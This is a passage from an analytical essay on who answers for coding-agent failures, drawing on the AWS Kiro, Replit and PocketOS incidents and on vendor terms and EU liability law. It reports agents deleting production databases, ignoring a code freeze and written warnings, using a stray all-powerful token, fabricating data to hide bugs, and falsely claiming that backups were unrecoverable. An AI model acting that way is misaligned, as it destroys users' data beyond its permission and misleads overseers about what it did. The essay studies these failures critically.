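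Amazon's account and the Financial Times's are more compatible than Amazon's tone suggests. Amazon accepted that AI tools were involved but called this a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. In its rebuttal, Amazon gave no other figure for how long the interruption lasted and did not deny that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment. The Financial Times's original story included the "user error" explanation.

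They disagreed more directly about a second incident. Several Amazon employees told the newspaper that AI tools had been involved in another recent disruption. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Both sides' evidence has weaknesses. The newspaper didn't name its sources, and readers can't tell how closely they had worked on the incident. Amazon presumably has the full records, but it sells Kiro and so has a commercial reason to blame the user. Its rebuttal included no timeline and no log of what Kiro did.

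### Who decided what at AWS

If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment when it might have repaired it. Engineers chose to let Kiro make the changes. Somebody had given the role wider permissions than Amazon expected. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access only after the outage, so it had evidently allowed at least some unreviewed access before then. Engadget reports, in connection with Kiro, that Amazon's leaders had also set a goal of having 80% of developers use AI tools every week, which may have made engineers less willing to do a job by hand.

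Both accounts leave out the decision that let Kiro go ahead. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected". The authorisation prompt and the employee's permissions are separate controls. The broad permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why nobody stopped it. Either somebody approved Kiro's request, perhaps without reading it closely, or somebody had turned off the prompts and so approved actions in advance without knowing what they would be.

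A misconfigured role allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Kiro chose to delete it. Calling the outage either "user error" or "AI error" leaves out one of these causes. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but an engineer who knew the service might not have wanted to.

Under the delegation principle, Amazon as a company clearly must answer to its customers, whichever account is right. It is less clear which individuals must answer, because several people delegated something. Engineers gave a task to Kiro, managers gave the service to those engineers, and senior leaders encouraged everyone to use AI tools.

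### Amazon's dispute over the March 2026 reports

In March 2026 Amazon again disputed Financial Times reporting, this time about outages on its shopping site. It said the newspaper had wrongly suggested that AI-written code caused several of them. According to Amazon, none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

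However, its internal documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", according to *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026). CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before a staff meeting about the outages. The published reports don't show whether the deletion corrected an early mistake or removed an embarrassing truth.

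Even by Amazon's account, it is not obvious who should answer for the wiki incident. The engineer made the decision, so on the simplest reading the engineer answers for it. But somebody had left the wiki out of date, and Amazon said its own systems had let the team's error have a broader impact than it should have. Whoever designed those systems is therefore partly responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

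The main objection to the delegation principle is that it can put the blame on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures despite having little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and pilots used to relying on automation suddenly had to fly by hand.

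The ploeh blog's *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026) predicts the same fate for programmers. According to the post, vendors will say they never meant anyone to use their systems without supervision, and managers will say they paid the programmer to handle the technical side, so the scapegoat will usually be somebody at the bottom of the organisation. Its example is James Robert Liang, an engineer who went to prison over the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The case only weakly supports the prediction, because Liang had admitted taking part in a conspiracy to deceive regulators, whereas the prediction is about people blamed for a machine they couldn't control.

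The objection is still serious for coding agents. The most obvious delegator is the person who types the task. In the subscription company, that is the billing employee, who chose neither the definition of a duplicate account nor the agent's power to delete accounts, and may not have been free to refuse to use the agent. If "whoever delegated" means this employee, the principle makes it easy for the company's managers to blame them.

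### Blame and the power to set permissions

Defenders of the principle can reply that whoever could have narrowed the agent's access, required a second person's approval or kept the agent away from production should answer for the damage those limits would have prevented. On this reading, the relevant delegator at the subscription company is the person who allowed the agent to delete customer accounts at all.

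Responsibility is easiest to place when one person has all of this power. Nolan describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, who was updating a website with Claude Code when it began destroying the live system, including a database with years of course data. A small setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. AWS support staff helped him recover the data. In his own account, Grigorev admitted that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". He had let it handle the whole change by itself, which removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion. He controlled those checks, so it was fair for him to take the blame.

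At AWS, the employee using Kiro may not have had that control. If someone else configured the role, "user error" blames the user for an administrator's mistake. Amazon said the permissions were "broader than expected", which doesn't establish whether the employee knew about them. These points support Elish's objection. But Amazon didn't name the employee or announce any punishment, and it changed its own controls, including by making peer review mandatory, which suggests it wasn't only looking for a scapegoat.

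Tracing who had the power to set permissions gives a more precise answer. Whoever configured the role should explain why it was so broad, and whoever set the rules for production access should explain why those rules did not already require peer review. The engineers should explain why they chose Kiro for the job and, if it requested approval before deleting the environment, why they gave it. Several people then share responsibility, but each answers only for what they could have done differently.

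The reply works less well when an agent makes a bad choice within sensible permissions. Repairing cloud services sometimes requires deleting things, so a correctly configured role might still have let Kiro remove the environment. A billing agent may need to edit the file that contains the grace period. In such cases somebody must answer for judging the agent fit for the work, as well as for the access it had.

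Nissenbaum's problem of many hands can also return when too many people share the power to set permissions. An administrator configures the role, a security team writes the policy, and a senior leader sets a target for using AI tools. A company can reduce this problem if, before the agent starts work, it names one person who can restrict or stop the agent and will answer for what it does. For a service like Cost Explorer, that would be someone with authority over access to its production systems, who may not be the engineer on duty.

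Amazon both sold Kiro and used it, so it bore the loss whether the user or the agent was at fault. If an engineer at another company had lost an environment the same way while using Kiro, whether the cause was classed as "user error" or "AI error" could have determined whether that company or Amazon had to pay.

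## The view that a computer can be held to account by inspecting and correcting it

Masley argues that an agent itself can be held to account, because people already hold computers to much higher standards than they hold one another and have better ways of enforcing those standards. The two previous views assume that this is impossible, so they look for a person to answer for the agent's decision.

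### Masley's case for correction

Masley agrees that nobody can socially punish a computer. But he sees punishment as a clumsy way to get better behaviour, since many people behave just as badly after it. With software, people can change the behaviour directly. He imagines a company that treats its staff the same way, performing brain surgery on Martha because she keeps giving wrong answers and killing Bill because his replacement will be half a second faster at each task. This would change behaviour more reliably than a reprimand, but it would be deeply evil, whereas companies do the equivalent to software all the time and nobody minds.

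His main example is a Waymo self-driving car that ran over a cat in San Francisco. By his rough estimate, human drivers hit 75 to 150 times as many animals as Waymos do over the same distance, and many drive off before anyone can read the number plate. A Waymo has the company's name painted on it, so people know whom to complain to, and the company can reprogram its cars.

The same reasoning applies to a coding agent. Suppose the subscription company's agent mistakes a married couple's accounts for duplicates and deletes them. The company can read the database command it ran, add a rule against matching accounts by surname and address, and test the rule on a copy of the customer records the same afternoon. An analyst who made the same mistake might promise to be careful and then forget. If the vendor corrects the agent, the fix can also reach every customer who uses it, whereas dismissing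 one analyst does little to improve analysts at other companies.

But in the Waymo example, the company responds to pressure. Masley says that even minor bad publicity could cost Waymo a lot of money, which gives the company, but not the cars, a strong reason to improve them. His example therefore shows that a company with something to lose can correct its machines well, which someone could accept while thinking that only people and companies can be accountable.

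People can correct an agent only after somebody notices its mistake. Somebody will notice a dead cat, but if the agent lengthens a grace period and the reported number of failed renewals falls, the change looks like a success and nobody will think to correct the agent.

### Records that help to hold people accountable

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who writes about AI and law, argues more narrowly in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that digital technology should make it easier to hold people responsible, because it can keep records that would be unbearably tedious to keep by hand. Some AI professionals object that machine-learning systems are too complex for anyone to explain. She replies that auditors who examine a company look for evidence that people followed the proper procedures, and never ask how its employees' synapses work. A company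 can keep the same kind of evidence about an AI system, including who built it, how they tested it and what it did in use.

The subscription company could record who gave the agent permission to delete accounts, when, and after which tests. The chief executive could then question the head of billing about those choices even if nobody could explain the model's calculations.

Companies can also use digital technology to hide or delete records. Bryson therefore suggests that the law could treat a failure to take proper measures for accountability as negligence.

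She doesn't think records make the machine itself accountable. In her view the law works mainly by dissuading people from doing wrong, and no penalty a court can impose would matter to an AI system. A programmer can easily write a program that outputs "Don't put me in jail!", but can't give it a person's aversion to losing social status and years of a finite life. She calls an AI system that was itself held accountable "the ultimate shell company", because the people who chose to run it could shift the blame onto it.

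Bryson and Masley both want people to inspect machines closely, Masley so that the machine behaves better next time and Bryson so that the right person can be blamed. After a model deletes an account, its vendor could retrain it so that it never does so again, and nobody would have to ask who gave it access to the accounts.

### Companies already make decisions that nobody owns

Masley can fairly say that his opponents compare computers with an ideal manager who takes responsibility for every decision. Dan Davies, a former banking regulator, doubts that organisations work like that. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), he describes a corporation as an artificial intelligence because it can make decisions that none of its members intended. In *Beyond Accountability* (2025), he quotes the sentence attributed to IBM and asks whether it is true.

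Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that produces a decision with no identifiable human owner. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on his book, gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. Later, a guest arrives and the room isn't ready. The clerk can offer a voucher, but neither the guest nor the clerk can tell the executive what the cut has done.

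Davies at first meant to write about how terrible accountability sinks are. He explains in Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025) that he changed his mind after about a year, because a modern economy is too complicated for individuals to make every decision and answer for it personally. Sometimes people also want decisions to be impersonal, as when a judge follows the written law rather than a private whim. He thinks an accountability sink is harmful because it stops the people affected by a decision from influencing the system that made it. He wants organisations to rebuild this feedback, which he considers more fundamental than accountability.

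This partly supports Masley, because the agent should be compared with the billing department as it was before, where perhaps nobody could have said who chose a 7-day grace period. But Davies's argument also shows that Masley's leaves out whether customers can get a mistake fixed. The company may be able to correct its agent, but that doesn't help a customer whose account the agent has deleted if her complaint goes to a support chatbot that can only apologise. She needs to reach somebody who can restore the account and change the rule.

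Davies also proposes a "fundamental law" that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. With a coding agent, the vendor has much of that power, and the customer who suffers from the agent's mistakes has little.

### The Replit incident of July 2025

Replit is a platform on which people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin used it to vibe code an app, without a developer, for SaaStr, his company, which runs a community and events for software entrepreneurs. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, according to *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a news report from The Register reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The next day he complained that Replit had been inventing data and reports to cover up bugs, and then he found that it had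 deleted his database.

The deletion happened during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the code. According to SaaStr's own account, *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze consisted only of these written instructions to the model, and Replit had no setting that would make the harness refuse changes. The app's test and live versions also shared a single database, which SaaStr hadn't realised, so a command that the agent ran while developing the app deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles from the live data.

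The agent then told Lemkin that Replit couldn't restore the database, because it had destroyed every version. This was false. On 19 July Lemkin reported that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, had worked. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Replit's own quick-start documentation said that a rollback covers database changes. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, nevertheless describes the data loss as permanent.

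Lemkin and SaaStr called the false statement a lie. A simpler explanation is that the model didn't have the information and produced a plausible answer anyway. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Either way, the statement nearly stopped SaaStr from recovering its data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

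### Who could correct the agent

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Within days Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones. It also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation on backups, and started work on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. According to Replit's documentation, *Development and production*, a published app now gets its own production database.

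Replit's response is good evidence for Masley's view. A company could hardly retrain all its employees within a week so that none could ever repeat a particular mistake, but Replit could put a barrier between its agent and its customers' live data. It didn't need to alter the two Claude models from Anthropic that the agent ran on, and the changes it announced were to its own platform and harness.

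SaaStr couldn't have made any of these changes. It could restore the data, complain, leave, or write more instructions, though the agent had already ignored earlier ones. Lemkin complained in public and the story went viral, which may have made Replit act sooner than it would have for a customer with no audience.

The correction was also incomplete. According to the AI Incident Database's copy of the report, Lemkin wrote on 20 July that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit, and the agent broke the freeze again seconds later. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would solve this. That mode prevents changes while it is on, but it doesn't let the user lock a live system against the agent.

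SaaStr lost time and nearly lost its data, and Replit had to defend its reputation. There were no consequences for the agent, which Lemkin was using again the next day.

### Why a "confession" is not a record of causes

Accountability also requires an explanation, and the Replit agent gave one that seemed very frank. It said it had "panicked" when database queries returned nothing, had run a command without permission and had violated explicit instructions, and it called this "a catastrophic failure on my part". Many news reports treated the statement as a confession.

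The agent produced the text in response to a leading question. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent's reply, quoted in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, repeats the accusation almost word for word. According to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*, Lemkin pressed hard and even asked the agent to write a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support staff. Goedecke thinks forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a really bad idea.

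When a model is asked why it deleted data, it generates its reply from the text of the conversation so far. If that text includes the command that deleted the data, the model can report the command correctly. But the text doesn't include the calculations that led the model to choose the command, so it can't consult them when it gives a reason. People who delete something by accident often say they panicked, so "panicked" is a likely word in the reply whether or not anything resembling panic took place.

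The Replit agent's statements varied widely in reliability. According to LatestLY, the agent named the command it had run, "npm run db:push", which anyone with a log of its actions could check. It also said it had destroyed months of work, although SaaStr says the app had been in development for nine days. Its claim about the backups was wrong. All these statements sounded equally confident, so Lemkin couldn't have told from the wording which to believe.

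Asking again doesn't solve the problem. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) points out that a model may describe its own capabilities differently each time, even when the prompt is identical. Replit's agent also used two models, so the one that explained the deletion may not have been the one that carried it out.

An explanation like this can still end up in the official account. SaaStr's account says that the agent deleted the data after it "panicked" at the empty queries, but the agent is the only known source for that explanation. The same caution applies to the confession that another coding agent produced after deleting data belonging to PocketOS, a software company.

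A reader who commented on Masley's essay argued that human explanations are better than an AI system's. The reader said that a driver's memory of an accident may be partly reconstructed but rests on thoughts the driver really had, whereas an AI system's story has no connection to its computation. The claim about AI systems is probably too strong, because the same model, looking at the same conversation, may sometimes identify what influenced it. Experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

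### How to test a stated reason

Bryson describes the basic method, which is to vary what goes into a system and see what changes in the output. People can do this even if nobody understands how the system works inside. If the output also varies by chance, they can repeat the test and calculate probabilities.

Replit could in principle test the claim about panic by setting up a copy of Lemkin's project as it was just before the deletion, then running the agent 100 times with the empty query results and 100 times with normal ones. If the agent deleted the database in 40 of the first 100 runs and 2 of the second 100, the empty results evidently mattered. If it deleted the database equally often in both, its explanation was wrong. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has published such a test.) Outsiders can't run the test because it requires the exact prompts, models and settings, and The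 Stack noted that Lemkin hadn't posted his precise prompts or the entire sequence of events.

OpenAI is trying to make models report their own misconduct more reliably. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, quoting MIT Technology Review, says that the company's researchers can get a model to explain how it carried out a task and, most of the time, to admit any bad behaviour. These reports could alert a company to problems it should check, such as an agent breaking a code freeze. But because models don't always confess, a company can't assume that nothing went wrong when an agent reports nothing. A model may also report correctly that it broke a rule but give the wrong reason.

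### What a log can settle

An action log is better evidence than a confession the model generates afterward, because the harness writes the log as the agent works. The log can record each command, the time, the account used and the result. As long as the agent can't edit the log, the model's later output doesn't change these entries.

SaaStr wants platforms to keep audit trails that show a company exactly what the AI did and why. A log can show what it did. Some agents also write out reasons before they act, and the harness can save those too. An angry customer's leading questions can't have influenced reasons written before the action, but the model generated them as text like any other, so they need the same kind of testing as explanations it gives afterward.

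Somebody must also be able to use the log. Davies told Salon that a system of control has to be at least as complex as whatever it controls, which is why managers always have more information than they can handle. The head of billing can't read thousands of commands a day. She can set limits and look closely only when something crosses them, as managers do with departments they don't understand in detail. An alert when the agent deletes more than ten accounts in an hour would be more useful to her than the complete log. But it wouldn't catch the longer grace period, because that change takes a single ordinary edit.

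### What correction leaves to people

Inspecting and correcting a computer can provide much of what people want from accountability. A good log can be a more reliable record of what the agent did than most witnesses' accounts. A vendor can also change its platform to make the agent much less likely to repeat a mistake. Masley thinks the only purpose of holding anyone accountable is better conduct, and if that is right, little beyond inspection and correction matters.

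But customers who have lost their accounts usually want more than a promise that it won't happen to others. They may want compensation, which an agent with no money can't pay. They may also want somebody to justify the decision, and a log can't do that.

Correction also depends on someone having a reason to do it. Replit had a reason, because it could lose customers who complained. If the subscription company's agent keeps treating married couples as duplicates, the company can tighten its own rules and permissions, but only the vendor can change how the model tends to behave or the product's default settings. The vendor may see no reason to do so if its other customers haven't complained.

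## The view that the makers of agents and platforms should answer

On this view, the makers of agents and platforms should answer for much of what coding agents do. They include the company that trains the model, the company that builds the agent tool around it, and the company that runs the platform the agent acts on. A vendor that would otherwise have no reason to correct its product might have one if it had to pay for the harm the product causes.

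Vendors choose the default settings and, as Farrag and Saber found, often don't state them. They also hear about failures from all their customers, while the subscription company sees only its own failures. If its agent deletes the wrong accounts, the company can't tell whether this is rare or happens somewhere every week.

A vendor's fix reaches every customer, and it can also take far less work than a separate fix by each one. Suppose 5,000 companies keep their data on the same platform, and each spends a day building a way to undo deletions. Together they spend about twenty years of working time on something the platform's own engineers could perhaps build in a few weeks. Legal economists call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "least-cost avoider", and many of them think that party should bear the loss.

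### How an agent deleted PocketOS's production data

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments, customers and vehicles. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X that the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote while he was still trying to recover the data. He had already contacted lawyers and had an obvious interest in blaming his suppliers, but his hosting platform, Railway, later confirmed the main technical steps.

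Crane's account puts the incident on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote on a Saturday that it happened "yesterday afternoon", and mentioned that Railway had posted something the day before the incident, on 23 April. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026) gives the same date.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system, it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is where Railway stores a database's files.

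To do this, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, but the token gave access to everything in the Railway account. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give the platform commands. Railway's system immediately deleted the volume, which held the production data, without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

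Nobody has shown why the agent chose that volume. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This "confession" is no better evidence than the Replit agent's, and *Empty Pockets*, an article on the software-failure website The Daily WTF, rejects it as an explanation.

The volume's backups disappeared too. Crane thought Railway had stored them in the volume itself, and he quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The most recent other copy he could find was three months old. But Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that the request also triggered deletions of linked records, which made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway also keeps "disaster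 backups" at another site.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, though the payment system was still billing them.

Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes, and that Cooper replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it on Sunday, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026, ABC News). Crane and Cooper both said the recovery took 30 minutes, counting from when Cooper stepped in. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database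 in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS had to work from the old backup for two days.

### What Crane blamed on Cursor and Railway

Crane blamed the incident on Cursor, Railway and the backup design. Critics, above all The Daily WTF, replied that PocketOS was also to blame.

| Crane's complaint | What the vendor replied or changed | What critics said PocketOS should have done |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's agent ran a destructive command despite written rules and advertised guardrails | Cursor made no statement that reporters could find that week | Supervise the agent and keep its protections switched on |
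| Railway's API deleted a volume without confirmation | Railway now holds such deletions for 48 hours, so that customers can undo them | Guard the token, since a platform will assume that whoever holds it means what they ask |
| The token could do anything in the account | Railway said narrower tokens existed, but promised to make the choice clearer | Check a token's powers when creating it, and never leave it lying in a file |
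| The backups vanished with the volume | Railway now delays the deletion of backups too | Read the documentation and keep recent backups with a second provider |
| After 30 hours Railway couldn't say whether it could recover the data | Railway restored the data on Sunday | Have a recovery plan that doesn't depend on one company |

Cursor's share of the blame is hard to judge. Crane quotes its documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands which might destroy a production environment. The Daily WTF replies that he overstates the protection it describes. When an outside service is connected through MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, a person must approve every action in Cursor until the user exempts the service. But this doesn't fully answer Crane, because the agent sent the request with curl, a general-purpose command for contacting web services,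 rather than through Railway's MCP connection.

Responsibility for the deletion depends heavily on whether somebody at PocketOS had told Cursor to run such commands without asking. The Daily WTF assumes that the team had turned the protections off, but offers no evidence about the team's settings. Crane describes none of them except the written safety rules. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted that neither company had addressed its part in the deletion.

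Crane also lists earlier cases. In December 2025, he writes, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a "critical bug" in Plan Mode after an agent kept running commands when told to stop. Plan Mode is supposed to prevent the agent from changing anything until the user approves. If Crane's account is accurate, Cursor knew four months before the PocketOS incident that one of its barriers could fail.

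The evidence about Railway is better because it published its own account. Crane claimed that every Railway token gave its holder full control. Abdelwahab answered that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, though he conceded that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the job needed. The Daily WTF's writer created a token and found that even the narrowest kind could do anything within its environment. A token for managing the live services' web addresses could therefore have deleted the live database. Railway was right that narrower tokens existed, but its customers needed one that could only change web addresses. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's forum after the incident, a customer using the name sungkhum asked whether the company would change the design, and somebody replied that scoped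 keys "would be nice".

The Daily WTF doubts that an API should ask for confirmation. Most cloud providers' APIs don't, and a company's automatic scripts can't stop to type the name of a volume. Railway's solution lets a script request a deletion and carry on with its work, but gives a person 48 hours to notice and reverse it. Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their projects by hand, already offered the same delay. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, says that the company extended it to the API after seeing what happened to PocketOS.

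Railway had reason to know about the danger eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. On 13 April, a customer trying to fix a storage conflict used the same API request and deleted the wrong volume. The customer asked for help on Railway's forum (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The reply did not mention disaster backups.

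That earlier loss supports the argument that vendors see patterns their customers can't. Crane had no reason to know about the other customer's volume, but Railway's staff had read about it and could have extended the delay then. Railway made the change only after a post with more than 6.8 million views, and then did so within a week, although Cooper told ABC News that the company was already developing the improvements it was discussing with Crane. The earlier customer didn't mention an AI agent, so the missing delay was a risk to people working without agents too.

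Critics have a strong case about the token and the backups. The Daily WTF notes that the three-month-old copy suggests PocketOS had once kept backups elsewhere and then stopped. Crane conceded part of this in a reply quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." But he compared himself to a driver who paid for airbags and found after a crash that the car had none. The comparison fits any protection that a vendor advertised and didn't provide, but it fits the backups less well because Railway had warned in its documentation that deleting a volume would also delete its backups.

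As with the AWS outage, "user error" and a vendor's failure were both among the causes. PocketOS could have avoided its two days of disruption by keeping the token somewhere safer or making a fresh backup elsewhere. Cursor might have avoided it by stopping the command, and Anthropic by training the model to ask before it deletes anything. But Railway's delay protects all its customers from the same mistake, whichever agent they use and however careless they have been. For this kind of harm, Railway looks like the least-cost avoider.

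### What vendors' terms put on the user

Vendors' contracts mostly place responsibility on users instead. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, examined 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood on 12 February 2026. Two researchers independently read the documents and compared how they divided rights and responsibilities. Across the nine vendors, users typically receive whatever rights the vendor has in the output, along with responsibility for checking that it is correct and lawful to use.

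OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's consumer terms make the user bear the entire risk of using the service and cap Anthropic's total liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user paid. Several vendors also require an indemnity, a promise to cover the vendor's losses from certain claims. Replit's indemnity covers any loss Replit suffers because of a customer's use of the platform. If the subscription company used Replit's agent to run its renewals, and a subscriber sued Replit over a deleted account, the subscription company might have to pay Replit's costs. Cursor's indemnity is narrower and covers claims from unauthorised use, violations of law or content the user submitted.

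OpenAI also indemnifies its business customers against certain claims about output, but not if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. Under a rule like this, the vendor has to build the protections and the customer has to leave them on.

These clauses fit code better than they fit actions. Owning the output helps someone who wants to sell a program an agent wrote, but it didn't help PocketOS, whose agent's only output was a deletion. Treude observes that the terms treat whatever an agent does as an extension of its user's intent, however much it did on its own. Among the terms he quotes, only Anthropic's expressly cover "Actions" such as manipulating software, and they put the risk of those on the user too. Treude thinks this arrangement made sense when a person reviewed each suggestion before using it, but doubts that it still does when agents make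 long series of changes.

Treude's findings are an imperfect guide to what a business would recover after a loss. Several of the documents are general or consumer terms, and a large company may negotiate better ones. The documents also go out of date quickly. OpenAI, Cursor and Sourcegraph had all issued new versions in the six weeks before Treude read them, though one Amazon document dated from April 2023. A company that wants to know what it could recover has to read the version in force on the day of its loss.

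Vendors have good reason to write such terms. A customer who pays $20 a month can give an agent access to a database worth millions, and the vendor has no say in it. But a vendor whose liability stops at the subscription fee gains almost nothing from preventing a large loss, apart from protecting its reputation. Railway and Replit both acted after customers' complaints had spread widely, which suggests that concern for reputation can move vendors to act, at least when the customer has an audience.

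### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The clearest attempt to make software companies pay is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Vendors release new versions of their agents every few weeks, so courts may have to decide when an updated agent counts as a new product.

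Under the European Union's directive, software is a product. According to its preamble, this holds whether the software runs on the customer's device or reaches them over the internet, and a company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

The manufacturer is strictly liable, but the injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. It is hard for an outsider to prove a defect in a language model, so the directive shifts some of the burden. A court must presume a defect if, for example, the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required, or if technical complexity makes proof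 excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove that the product wasn't defective.

The preamble also deals with something close to Matthias's responsibility gap. Under the new rules, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. A warning that the product may make mistakes doesn't make a defective product safe. A contract also can't limit what the injured person may claim, so a $100 cap would have no effect on a claim under the directive.

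Manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but not merely because a third party also contributed. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, leaving the companies to settle their shares among themselves.

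The directive wouldn't help Crane, though, even if the deletion had happened in the EU in 2027. Only human beings can be injured persons under it, and PocketOS is a company. It also excludes the destruction of data that anyone uses professionally, even if they also use it privately, which rules out PocketOS's reservations database. Lost income and extra staff time don't support a claim either without other damage behind them, because they are "pure economic loss". And because Railway restored the data, PocketOS might have found it hard to show that the deletion itself had cost it anything.

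The directive would not help PocketOS's customers either. Most rental firms are companies rather than natural persons. A person who rents out cars under their own name is a natural person, but their booking records are still professional data. A traveller who found no reservation at the desk could have paid for a taxi or missed a wedding, but the lost record belonged to a business system, and the taxi fare is pure economic loss. The rental firms and travellers might still have claims under a contract or under national negligence laws, which the directive leaves in place.

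The directive could help someone who uses a coding agent at home. In one of the earlier cases Crane lists, a user asked Cursor to find duplicate articles and it deleted a dissertation, applications and personal files. A European with a similar complaint about an agent covered by the new rules could seek compensation for lost family photographs. Compensation for a dissertation might be harder to get, since the vendor could argue that its author used it professionally. If the files were backed up, there might be no financial loss to compensate, and if the user had let the agent work on the only copy, a court might reduce the award.

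Most losses a coding agent can cause a business therefore fall outside the strictest rules. The subscription company could not use the directive to recover the cost of 40,000 mistaken emails or a grace period that was too long. It would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, which probably puts the risk on the company, or show that the vendor had been negligent. But California's AB 316 would stop the vendor from blaming the agent's autonomy.

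### What vendors cannot know, and what liability might cost

Vendors can object that they don't know their customers' systems. Cursor may have had no way to tell from the request what the token allowed or what was in the volume, and Anthropic knew even less about PocketOS than Cursor did. Engineers often do want to delete a volume. A vendor that had to pay whenever an agent deleted something important would end up paying for customers' own mistakes in storing data and tokens.

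The objection is weaker for a platform. Railway hosted the volume, and its API treated a request to destroy a customer's live data like any other request. Railway didn't need to understand the car-rental business to know that customers sometimes delete the wrong thing. A delay before data is deleted works without anyone judging whether the deletion is wise.

The objection is much stronger for management decisions. When the subscription company's agent changes its grace period from 7 days to 21, the vendor can see only that a number has gone up. Whether the change is a mistake depends on how many customers eventually pay, how much cash the company has and how it wants to treat people who are short of money. Only the company could know these things, and even it may not know them all. Making the vendor pay would shift the loss to a business that could have prevented it only by refusing to let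 the agent edit the file.

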